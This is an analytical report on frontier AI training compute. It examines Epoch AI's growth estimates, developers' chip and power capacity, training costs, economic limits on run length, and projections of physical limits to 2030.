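There is even less evidence about the training compute of Astra's rivals. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives capabilities index scores for Astra (166), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (162). But Epoch AI still names Grok 4 as the largest known training run, so none of the three has an accepted compute estimate above Grok 4's.

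### The largest runs and the best models

From 2023 to 2025, the largest training runs used far more compute than the best available models, though forecasts of the two are easily confused. According to Epoch AI, most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. That is growth of at most 1.6x a year, whereas growth of 4.5x a year would have raised compute 43-fold.

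These are some of the estimates in Epoch AI's 2025 review of models above 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Main basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6x | Anthropic's remarks about cost |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7x | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8x | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8x | Parameters and training tokens |
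| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.0x | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.1x | Comparison with other models |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22x | Hardware, training time and xAI's statements |

The "less than three times" claim is probably right about most of these models, but it is less certain than it sounds. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which Epoch converts to between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the top of that range is nearly five times GPT-4's compute. Epoch has no numerical estimate for o3. It also names Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as above the threshold, but lists it at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2.5 times GPT-4, with training still under way.

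xAI, meanwhile, had much the largest known runs without a clear lead in quality. Reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer, which quotes CSET's Andrew Lohn saying that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Astra probably brought the two series back together, since it led Epoch's index in September 2026 and may also be the largest run. If so, the compute behind the best model jumped in 2026 by much more than the largest run did.

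### The models behind the 5x figure

Epoch's dashboard doesn't name the top-5 language models behind its figure of 5x a year, but they can reasonably be inferred from the 2025 review. With Grok 4 added to the review's list, the five largest models in July 2025 are Grok 4, Grok 3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth.

The most recent points on the trend line are weak evidence. Grok 3 and Grok 4 come from one company. The Claude Opus 4 figure is a guess based on another guess, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The GPT-4.5 figure is probably several times too low, and Behemoth was unfinished.

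The geometric mean of the five is 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Replacing xAI's two models with the next two on the list would lower the mean by a factor of 2.5, to 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Over the five and a half years from the start of 2020, that would reduce growth from 5x to 4.2x a year. Using the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 instead would raise the rate to about 5.3x. (A regression would respond somewhat differently from this comparison of endpoints.) Both results are within Epoch's interval of 4x to 6x, so the rate up to mid-2025 doesn't depend on any one of these doubtful estimates.

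Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) reports that data on closed frontier models are limited beyond early 2025. Epoch can't estimate training compute from benchmark scores for most leading models, because they are now reasoning models and it doesn't apply that method to them. The 5x figure is therefore a measurement for 2020 to about the middle of 2025, and applying it to 2026 is an extrapolation.

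### What counts as a model's training compute

Even if developers fully disclosed their compute use, forecasters would still have to decide what to count. The usual series counts only the final training run, which is a small part of what developers spend on research and development compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6 percent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

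MiniMax's higher share depends largely on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share is 12.2 percent. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations because experiments leave chips idle more often.

At these shares, total research compute is 4 to 10 times the compute used in final training runs, compared with the 1.2 to 4 times that Cottier and colleagues estimated for developing single models. The total includes basic research and unreleased models. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did, although its final training run was smaller.

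Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at problems rather than adjusting the model's weights, and an analyst has to decide whether to count those attempts. Epoch AI's entry for AlphaGo Zero fell by a factor of about 250, possibly because Epoch changed whether it counted them. The choice made little difference to the total for OpenAI's first reasoning models, since Epoch put their extra training at 1 to 30 percent of the base model's compute. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, leaving out reinforcement learning halves the total.

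Reusing a base model has a larger effect. Epoch presumes that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o, with a training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If so, o3 took between 3.8 × 10²⁵ and 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP including the base model, and between 3.8 × 10²³ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the new training alone. Epoch's database includes the base model, which makes sense for comparing models. Adding up a company's compute this way counts the same run several times, so Denain and Wu count each base model once.

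Developers can also train a small model on text written by a larger one. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on data from a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have a total of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the larger model's training were counted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The larger model may also belong to a rival company. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, and MiniMax's compute figures would not include the compute used to train Claude.

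Developers began adopting reasoning training in late 2024, shortly before the public data became sparse, so the choice of definition most affects the part of the series that is already least certain.

### Company capacity as a substitute

A developer's stock of chips is easier to estimate than the compute used in its training runs, because data centres are visible from outside and investors ask about them. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines it by each chip's peak 8-bit speed relative to that of an Nvidia H100. The estimates cover both rented and owned chips, whether they are used for research, training or inference (running finished models for users).

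OpenAI is the only one of the five largest developers to have published its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 GW of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026) converts these figures into H100e using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling each year, with a delay for installation. This gives 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100e, a 17-fold increase in two years, or 4.1x a year. Power grew only about 3x a year, and the rest of the growth came from newer chips that do more arithmetic per watt.

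Rounding matters most for OpenAI's earliest power figure, 0.2 GW. If the true value was between 0.15 and 0.25 GW, power grew by between 2.7x and 3.6x a year. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from its spending on cloud computing. This estimate is close to the power-based one for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million H100e, but higher for the end of 2024, at 506,000. It implies that capacity grew 3.2x in 2025, compared with 4.5x on the power-based estimate. Epoch prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly.

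The latest values in the September 2026 data are for the end of 2025:

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 4.5x |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 3.8x |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | – | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | – |
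| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | – | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | – |

Anthropic's growth rate is less reliable than OpenAI's because the two capacity figures behind it come from different methods. Epoch estimated the first from reported cloud spending and based the second on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. OpenAI had an interest in how investors saw its rival, and the memo does not fit well with the spending reports. By the memo's figure, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but it spent only 42 percent as much on compute in 2025. The DeepMind figures depend on how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other uses, and Epoch calls its assumption about that split for 2024 "a fairly unprincipled guess".

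Only spending figures and plans are available for 2026 so far. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and estimates that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Some of that money went to higher prices. Epoch AI noted in May that GPU rental prices had risen about 30 percent during the year. The same article cites outside forecasts that each company will have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, and an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of 2027, OpenAI's power capacity would grow 2.5x a year from 2025, slightly slower than before.

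### Why capacity can grow while training runs do not

OpenAI's capacity grew about as fast as the 4x to 5x trend in training compute, but a company's capacity is not a reliable guide to how much compute it uses to train a model. SpaceXAI had the smallest capacity of the five companies in the table, about a third of OpenAI's, yet it trained the largest known model.

The missing link is the share of its chips that a developer gives to one run:

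training compute ≈ company capacity × share given to the run × utilisation × duration

The share of OpenAI's computing capacity used to train a single model seems to have fallen substantially. GPT-4.5's training probably began in May 2024, when the company had about 200,000 H100e, so the 40,000 to 100,000 chips used to train it were 20 to 50 percent of the total. Astra's 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips amount to about 250,000 H100e, which is 15 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 and a smaller share of its capacity by the time it trained Astra.

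Inference accounts for part of the difference. About three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to research and development in 2024, but only about half did in 2025. If OpenAI divided its computing capacity in the same proportions as its spending, its research capacity grew about threefold in 2025, while its total capacity grew 4.5-fold. Most research capacity goes to experiments, and the share is larger when developers are working out a new method such as reasoning training.

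A company may rent chips from several cloud providers in many places, but training across distant sites is less efficient, so its largest single site limits the size of a training run more than its total capacity does. Developers can also lease capacity to one another. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of xAI's two big data centres in Memphis, which increased Anthropic's capacity without increasing the world's supply of chips.

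Capacity is more useful as an upper limit on the size of a training run. All the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision, would perform 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The half it used for research would perform 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If training compute grew 4.5x a year from Grok 4, it would reach slightly more than that, 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, in September 2026. To stay on this trend, OpenAI would have had to stop almost every experiment for three months, or switch to 8-bit arithmetic and stop half of them.

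PC Gamer reports that OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor, which would raise the limit on its training compute. If these GPUs are no faster than Astra's and all work on one run, 90 days at the same utilisation would give 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

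## Growth broken down into spending, chips and training time

The hardware method multiplies four inputs (the number of chips, the speed of each, utilisation and duration), so changes in those four account for all growth in training compute. If each input grows by a constant factor every year, the growth factors multiply and their logarithms add:

g(compute) = g(chips) × g(speed) × g(utilisation) × g(duration)

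log g(compute) = log g(chips) + log g(speed) + log g(utilisation) + log g(duration)

An input's share of compute growth is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the sum of the logarithms for all inputs. If the number of chips doubled every year, chip speed grew 1.41x a year and nothing else changed, compute would grow 2.8x a year. The number of chips would account for two-thirds of that growth and speed for one-third, because 1.41 is about the square root of 2 and so has half its logarithm.

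### What has grown since 2018

Epoch AI applied this method to the running top 10 models since 2018. It fitted a separate log-linear trend to each input and resampled the models 500 times to get 80 percent intervals. The shares below follow from the central growth rates.

| Input | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x | 40% |
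| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.65x a year, but training compute grew 4.17x a year (3.74x to 4.62x). Epoch attributes the gap to missing data. Developers disclose different details about different models, so each trend is estimated from a different subset of models. For the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27x a year (3.58x to 4.93x), which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17x.

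Epoch left utilisation out because only 22 models had an estimate. Among those models, it rose 1.1x a year (90 percent interval 1.0x to 1.2x), enough to account for about 7 percent of the growth in compute. If utilisation had risen that fast across the frontier, compute should have grown faster than the product of the other three inputs, but it did not. This is weak evidence against a rise, because analysts often have to assume a utilisation figure to estimate compute. Utilisation also cannot exceed 100 percent, a limit it would reach within ten years if it grew 1.1x a year from 40 percent.

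The breakdown stays fairly similar when the frontier is defined differently. Using the top 5 or top 15 models makes no statistically significant difference, although with the top 5 the share of growth due to the number of chips rises from 40 to 48 percent. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed from 1.4x to 1.6x a year.

Individual models can differ considerably from the average. According to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, Google trained its NASv3 network on 800 GPUs in 2016, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 in 2024. The number of chips thus grew 1.46x a year. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's training clusters grew fourfold, from about 25,000 chips to about 100,000, while each chip's 16-bit speed rose eightfold. In logarithmic terms, faster chips therefore accounted for 60 percent of the growth in the clusters'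 computing power over those three and a half years.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers Nvidia's chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and finds that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years (1.62x a year) and 32-bit speed every 1.67 years (1.51x a year). Both rates are higher than Epoch's 1.41x, which covers a shorter period and the chips that developers actually trained on. Memory bandwidth, however, grew only about 1.23x a year. Chips are harder to keep busy when their speed grows faster than memory bandwidth, which is another reason not to count on rising utilisation.

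### What training runs cost

The "cost of a training run" can mean the purchase price of the whole cluster, or the share of the cluster's value that the run uses up (the amortised cost) plus electricity. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate $800 million by the first measure and $40 million by the second.

The twentyfold difference comes from depreciation. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value as fast as newer ones improve on them, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year:

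amortised cost ≈ value of the chips at the start × length of run in years × 0.14 × ln 10

A 95-day run therefore uses up about 8 percent of the cluster's value. If GPT-4's chips were two years old when training began, a cluster bought for $800 million would have been worth about $420 million, and 8 percent of that is about $35 million, excluding electricity. On average across models, chips make up 44 percent of the amortised cost, the rest of the servers 29 percent, networking between servers 17 percent and energy 9 percent.

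The amortised cost of training frontier models grew 2.4x a year from 2016 to 2023 (90 percent interval 2.0x to 2.9x). The purchase price of the hardware and the price of renting the same chip-hours from a cloud provider both grew 2.5x a year. If costs grew 2.4x a year from GPT-4, a training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Costs have so far exceeded that trend, which implies about $300 million for July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $500 million.

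Yet Epoch AI's 2026 dashboard shows training costs growing 3.5x a year. It gives no derivation, but Epoch may well have divided its 5x annual growth in compute by growth of about 1.4x in performance per dollar, which gives 3.6x. That calculation would describe frontier language models since 2020, while Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to the ten largest models of every kind since 2016.

The starting date explains about half the difference. In Epoch's cost list, costs grew 2.4x a year from Google's 2016 translation system GNMT, at $200,000, to Grok 4, but 2.9x a year from GPT-3, at $2 million in 2020, to Grok 4. The early part of the list also contains some oddly expensive models, which flatten the trend. AlphaGo Zero is listed at $600,000, three times the cost of GNMT for a tenth of the compute, probably because its cost still includes the simulated games that seem to have been dropped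 from its compute figure.

Google's TPU chips also flatten the cost trend. Google doesn't sell them, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate a price, based partly on production costs. That makes Google's models look cheap: Gemini 1.0 Ultra is listed at $30 million, less than GPT-4, though it used more than twice the compute. Without TPU-trained models, cost grows 3.0x a year (2.4x to 3.7x), but only 22 models remain in the sample. For forecasting the budget of the largest language model, about 3x is a better guide than the full-sample 2.4x. The dashboard's 3.5x doesn't deserve much weight without a derivation.

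### The economic limit on training time

Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4x a year (90 percent interval 1.3x to 1.5x) across 38 language models that ranked in the top 5 since 2020. Runs can't keep getting longer, because eventually a model would be out of date by the time it was released.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when a longer run stops being worthwhile. Take a developer with a fixed budget who must finish by a date T and has to choose a starting date S. Starting early leaves more time to train. Starting late buys better chips. If the computing power a dollar buys grows as e^(gt), the compute per dollar at the deadline is proportional to

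e^(gS) × (T − S)

Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

g × (T − S) − 1 = 0, so the best length is T − S = 1/g

With hardware improving at g = 0.281, or 1.32x a year, the best length for a training run is 3.6 years. A developer who waits can also train with better algorithms. Adding the 2022 estimate for algorithmic improvement, 0.541, to g shortens the best length to 1.2 years.

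Epoch later updated the inputs to 1.35x a year for hardware and 3x for algorithms (2x to 6x). Their natural logarithms, 0.30 and 1.10, add up to 1.40, so the limit on training time is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training time grows 1.4x a year, it reaches the limit in May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Algorithmic progress makes up nearly four-fifths of the sum that sets the limit, and it is also the least certain input.

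Training runs somewhat shorter or longer than the optimal 8.6 months do almost as well. By the same formula, a 6-month or 12-month run achieves about 94 percent of the best possible result, and a 100-day run achieves 71 percent. Since a developer gains little by extending a run from six months to nine and loses little by training for a year, growth in training time should slow gradually rather than stop on a particular date.

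How rising budgets are treated matters more. A growing budget gives a developer another reason to delay starting, and including it in the 2022 calculation cut the best run length to 6.5 months. Epoch left budgets out of the 8.6-month estimate because developers can add newly bought chips during a run, so they don't have to wait for the money. But in May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case with both mid-run chip additions and improving algorithms, in which budgets do matter. The training recipe is mostly fixed at the start, but when the budget grows fast, much of the compute arrives late. Starting later therefore loses little compute and gains a newer recipe. With the 2022 inputs, budget growth lowers the limit on run length from 1.2 years to 10.2 months.

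Epoch does not appear to have recalculated the crossover date with this correction. The corrected formula gives a limit of about 6.6 months with the newer inputs and budget growth of 3x a year. Training time growing at 1.4x a year would have reached that limit around July 2026.

Developers may not be making this trade-off. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* checked the theory against 95 past runs. The average run used a GPU 2.54 years out of date, which is not what a developer maximising compute per dollar would choose. Larger and longer runs were no different. The essay also argues that delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually gains nothing, because new chips arrive only every year or two. It adds that chips keep their value for other work after the run ends, which makes a late purchase less wasteful than the theory implies.

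These objections show that the theory doesn't accurately describe how developers decide how long to train. They are much weaker against its upper limit on training time, as the essay acknowledges. The longest run it cites lasted six months and dated from 2019. In a reply, an Epoch researcher agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the disadvantages of releasing late, but still expected a limit of roughly a year to hold. Competition also makes longer runs less likely, since a developer in a hurry will stop before the economic optimum.

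It is less clear that the very largest runs have been getting longer recently. Epoch AI's 2025 projection uses 100 days as a typical length for both GPT-4 and Grok 3, which came out almost two years apart. The 1.4x trend describes the top 5 over several years, so it may not hold for the single largest run.

### Growth without longer runs

Removing a factor of 1.4x from growth of 5x a year leaves 3.6x a year (5 ÷ 1.4). Over three years, the difference compounds to a factor of 2.7.

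Epoch AI made a similar comparison using data on individual models. It calculated how much compute each frontier language model would have used if its cluster had run for one year. This hypothetical compute grew 3.2x a year (90 percent interval 2.3x to 4.3x), compared with 4.8x for actual training compute. Only 19 of the 42 models had the necessary data, and the interval includes 3.6x.

Epoch's statement that longer runs supplied a third of the growth implies a bigger slowdown. Removing a third of the 5x annual growth, measured in logarithms, leaves 2.9x a year. The third comes from the decomposition of the top 10 models since 2018, in which training time grew 1.53x a year and the three inputs together grew 3.65x. In the newer series, training time grew 1.4x a year, which is only 21 percent of 5x growth on the same logarithmic scale. The newer series is the right one to use with the 5x figure,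 because both cover the top 5 language models since 2020.

If training runs stopped getting longer, developers would have to expand their clusters faster to keep compute growing 5x a year. With chip speed growing 1.41x a year, the number of chips would have to grow 3.5x a year, instead of the 2.5x needed if runs kept lengthening. Even 2.5x is well above the 1.69x that Epoch measured. The published figures don't quite agree, since Epoch also reports that the total speed of frontier training clusters grew 2.4x a year. With runs lengthening 1.4x a year, that implies compute growth of 3.4x, not 4.8x. Gaps in the cluster data are the most likely cause, and they mean that nobody knows very precisely how much faster chip numbers would have to grow if runs stopped lengthening.

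Recent construction suggests that developers could make up part of the difference. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3x a year. If the largest run keeps using the same share of the largest site for the same length of time, its compute will also grow 3.3x a year. For compute to grow 4.6x a year, runs would have to keep getting 1.4x longer each year, or training would have to be spread over several sites. The total supply of chips will eventually limit growth too, because the computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter is growing only 2.5x a year, and a training run can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share of the supply.

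### Epoch AI's projection model

The 2025 projection of how many models will exceed given compute thresholds puts these inputs to use. Epoch AI starts with the largest run of each year and replaces the number of chips with the money spent on them:

largest run = cluster cost × speed per dollar × utilisation × duration

The cluster cost is the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking. It starts at about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025, close to the estimated $4 billion for the first phase of Colossus, where xAI trained Grok 3. In the median scenario, it grows about 3x a year.

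Epoch projects speed per dollar from the H100, which it prices at $24,000 to $48,000 per chip, including the chip's share of servers and networking. It assumes chip speed grows 1.4x a year and the price per chip grows 1.0x to 1.2x, so a dollar buys about 1.3x as much speed as the year before. It also assumes utilisation is between 20 and 60 percent and doesn't grow.

The forecast for training time starts at 100 days. In the low case, competition keeps it there. In the high case, it grows 1.31x a year and levels off after 2030 at nine months. In the middle case, it initially grows 1.13x a year, much slower than the historical 1.4x.

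A rough calculation for early 2025 shows the steps. At $34,000 each, $3 billion buys about 88,000 H100s. At 16 bits and 50 percent utilisation, each does about 4.95 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and 100 days is 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds:

88,000 × 4.95 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Grok 3, from February 2025, used an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶.

After projecting the year's largest training run, Epoch assigns smaller amounts of compute to that year's other models. It bases these amounts on how far models fell short of the frontier from 2010 to 2024, adjusts the number of models that come within a tenth of the largest run, and samples as many models as it expects that year. These steps affect the count of models but not the growth of the frontier.

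### A spending trend derived from compute

The three growth rates multiply to 3 × 1.3 × 1.13 = 4.4x, which is the historical 4.6x apart from rounding. They match because Epoch worked out the spending rate by dividing the 4.6x by the other two rates:

4.6 ÷ (1.3 × 1.13) = 3.1x

Epoch explains in a note that it wanted the median scenario to continue the compute trend. An error in the 4.6x growth figure therefore carries into the spending figure, and from there into the compute forecast.

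Cottier and colleagues measured spending independently and found a lower rate, with the purchase price of frontier clusters growing 2.5x a year (interval 2.1x to 3.0x). The same division with historical inputs gives a similar figure, 4.6 ÷ (1.35 × 1.4) ≈ 2.4x. That was enough to sustain past compute growth because the length of training runs was also growing 1.4x a year. Epoch assumes that run length will grow only 1.13x a year, so spending growth has to rise to about 3x a year to keep compute on its old path. The breakdown shows this assumed acceleration in spending, which a curve fit does not, so anyone who doubts it can put in a lower number.

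The model's assumption that performance per dollar grows 1.3x a year may also be too low. Epoch AI finds that it has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, a rate that over five years would yield about twice as much compute from the same budget. But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the 1.49x rate, measured over less than four years, largely reflects one generation of chips. The Nvidia study's long-run figures, with 16-bit speed doubling every 1.43 years and release prices doubling every 5.03 years, imply growth of 1.41x a year.

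### Three scenarios for 2030

Epoch varied the cost of the largest cluster because it is by far the most uncertain of the three inputs to the largest run. In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction and then stop expanding, perhaps because AI progress disappoints. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and builders avoid the usual bureaucratic delays.

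Only the cluster costs in this table come from Epoch. The other columns are calculated from a starting point of $3 billion and 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the beginning of 2025, with speed per dollar growing 1.3x a year and training duration growing 1.13x a year.

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Growth in cost per year | Largest run at the start of 2030 (FLOP) | Growth in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
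| Conservative | $30 billion | 1.6x | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 2.3x |
| Median | $200 billion | 2.3x | 1.7 × 10²⁹ | 3.4x |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 3.2x | 8.6 × 10²⁹ | 4.7x |

On these figures, the median scenario's spending of $200 billion by the start of 2030 supports compute growth of about 3.4x a year, less than the 4.6x trend Epoch says it continues. The 3.4x rate is close to what would remain of 5x annual growth if training runs stopped getting longer. Spending that tripled every year from $3 billion would reach about $730 billion by the same date. Only the aggressive scenario keeps compute on its historical path.

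The conservative scenario's spending figures already look too low. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle at $35 billion, four years before the scenario's largest cluster reaches $30 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the data centre's cost covers more than computing hardware and its owners needn't use all of it for one training run. Still, for spending to level off at $30 billion, developers would now have to train on much less than they have built.

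In March 2025, Epoch also asked 13 of its staff to forecast the investment in the largest training run of 2028 and the number of models near the frontier in 2027. They gave a median and a 10th and 90th percentile for each, and the chosen scenarios roughly match the average answers. This shows that the scenarios reflect more than one analyst's view, but it adds little evidence about the future, since colleagues who work on the same data are likely to share its errors.

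The most useful test of the projections was how much electricity they would require. For each year, Epoch added up the compute of all the models it projected, then calculated how many chips would have to run all year to supply it and how much power they would draw. In the median scenario, this total is about five times the compute of the largest run. The first versions needed too much power, so Epoch lowered the median scenario's largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion and the aggressive scenario's from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion. After the cuts, training in 2030 would take about 50 GW in the median scenario and 700 GW in the aggressive one. Epoch expected around 100 GW for all AI worldwide that year. It judged the median scenario feasible and the aggressive one plausible but unlikely.

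Even the lowered median may be too high. The 50 GW covers only the training runs of the projected models, and Epoch considered it feasible for training to take half of all AI power. But final runs made up only 10 to 23 percent of research and development compute spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. If power is divided the same way, 50 GW for final runs implies 220 to 520 GW for all research and development, not counting the power needed to serve users. Either developers will devote a much larger share of their chips to final runs by 2030 than in the mid-2020s, or the largest run will be smaller than in the median scenario.

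## Studies of physical and economic limits

Before its 2025 projection, Epoch AI had studied the limits set by electricity, chip manufacturing, training data and communication delays in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Six years of 4x annual growth from the largest run at the time, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would also give 2.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

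"Feasible" here means that enough electricity, chips and data would be available to a developer. The cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch left open whether anyone would pay for it. The study supports only the bottom of the usual range of 4x to 5x growth a year. Over the same six years, growth of 4.5x a year would give 4.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and 5x would give 7.8 × 10²⁹, both more than the study found feasible.

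### The four physical limits

| Limit | Epoch AI's range for 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

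Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips. It started the power estimate from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Counting cooling and other equipment, each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, or 27 MW for the cluster. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. However, Epoch expected chips to do four times as much arithmetic per watt by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that again, and runs to last three times as long:

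27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

The last factor implies a run of about seven months, close to the economic limit on training time. A 100-day run of the same size would need about 12 GW.

A developer that couldn't get 6 GW at one campus could spread the run over several. Epoch projected that US data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that uses other than AI would take 60 GW. The largest company might have a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80 percent of its share into one run, which makes 8 GW. The main obstacle could be time, since new transmission lines take about ten years and new power plants were waiting about five years to connect to the grid. It would not be money, since Epoch put the cost of supplying the power at about 40 percent of the cost of the chips by 2030.

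A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalent chips. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, manufacturers would have to make about 100 million. Epoch's median projection of supply was well above that, with enough chips for a single run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The data estimate uses the "Chinchilla" rule, which says that a model makes the best use of its compute with about 20 training tokens per parameter. The indexed web holds around 500 trillion tokens of text after the removal of duplicates, enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters:

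6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion = 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Text alone would therefore fall short of 2 × 10²⁹. Epoch thought that images and video could roughly triple the supply, but it was very unsure how much text an image is equivalent to, so its estimate for data spans more than three orders of magnitude. Epoch left out text written by AI models.

Latency could limit the size of training runs because chips must finish one batch of tokens and update the weights before they start the next. Each layer of a model takes at least about 110 microseconds per batch, and larger models have more layers and need more batches. Using larger batches reduces the number needed, but this helps only up to a point. Even the low estimate of this limit is 15 times the size of the run that Epoch judged feasible, so latency is unlikely to constrain training before 2030.

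### What has changed since 2024

Power capacity has grown faster than Epoch AI expected. Its study implied that the largest company would have about 10 GW for AI in 2030, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects to reach at least that in 2027. By July 2026, AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Single sites are also growing quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that each year the power needs of the leading systems had doubled and their hardware cost had grown 1.9x. The largest sites now draw about 1 GW, so if power needs kept doubling every year, one would reach 6 GW around mid-2029.

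However, the study overestimated the share of a company's capacity that would go to one training run. Epoch reached its estimate of 80 percent by dividing compute only between training new models and serving old ones, which leaves none for experiments. GPT-6 Astra's cluster was about 15 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. At that share, a developer would need 53 GW in total to put 8 GW into a single run.

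The chip forecast has held up well. Epoch AI assumed that production would grow 30 to 100 percent a year and that each year's new chips would be 1.44x as fast as the previous year's, so new computing capacity would grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year. Epoch AI's latest measurement, published in October 2026, is 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI also found that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory held back AI chip production in 2025, as the study predicted, while processor dies did not.

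By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, triple the total a year earlier. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the total will pass Epoch's figure of 100 million for 2030 during 2027.

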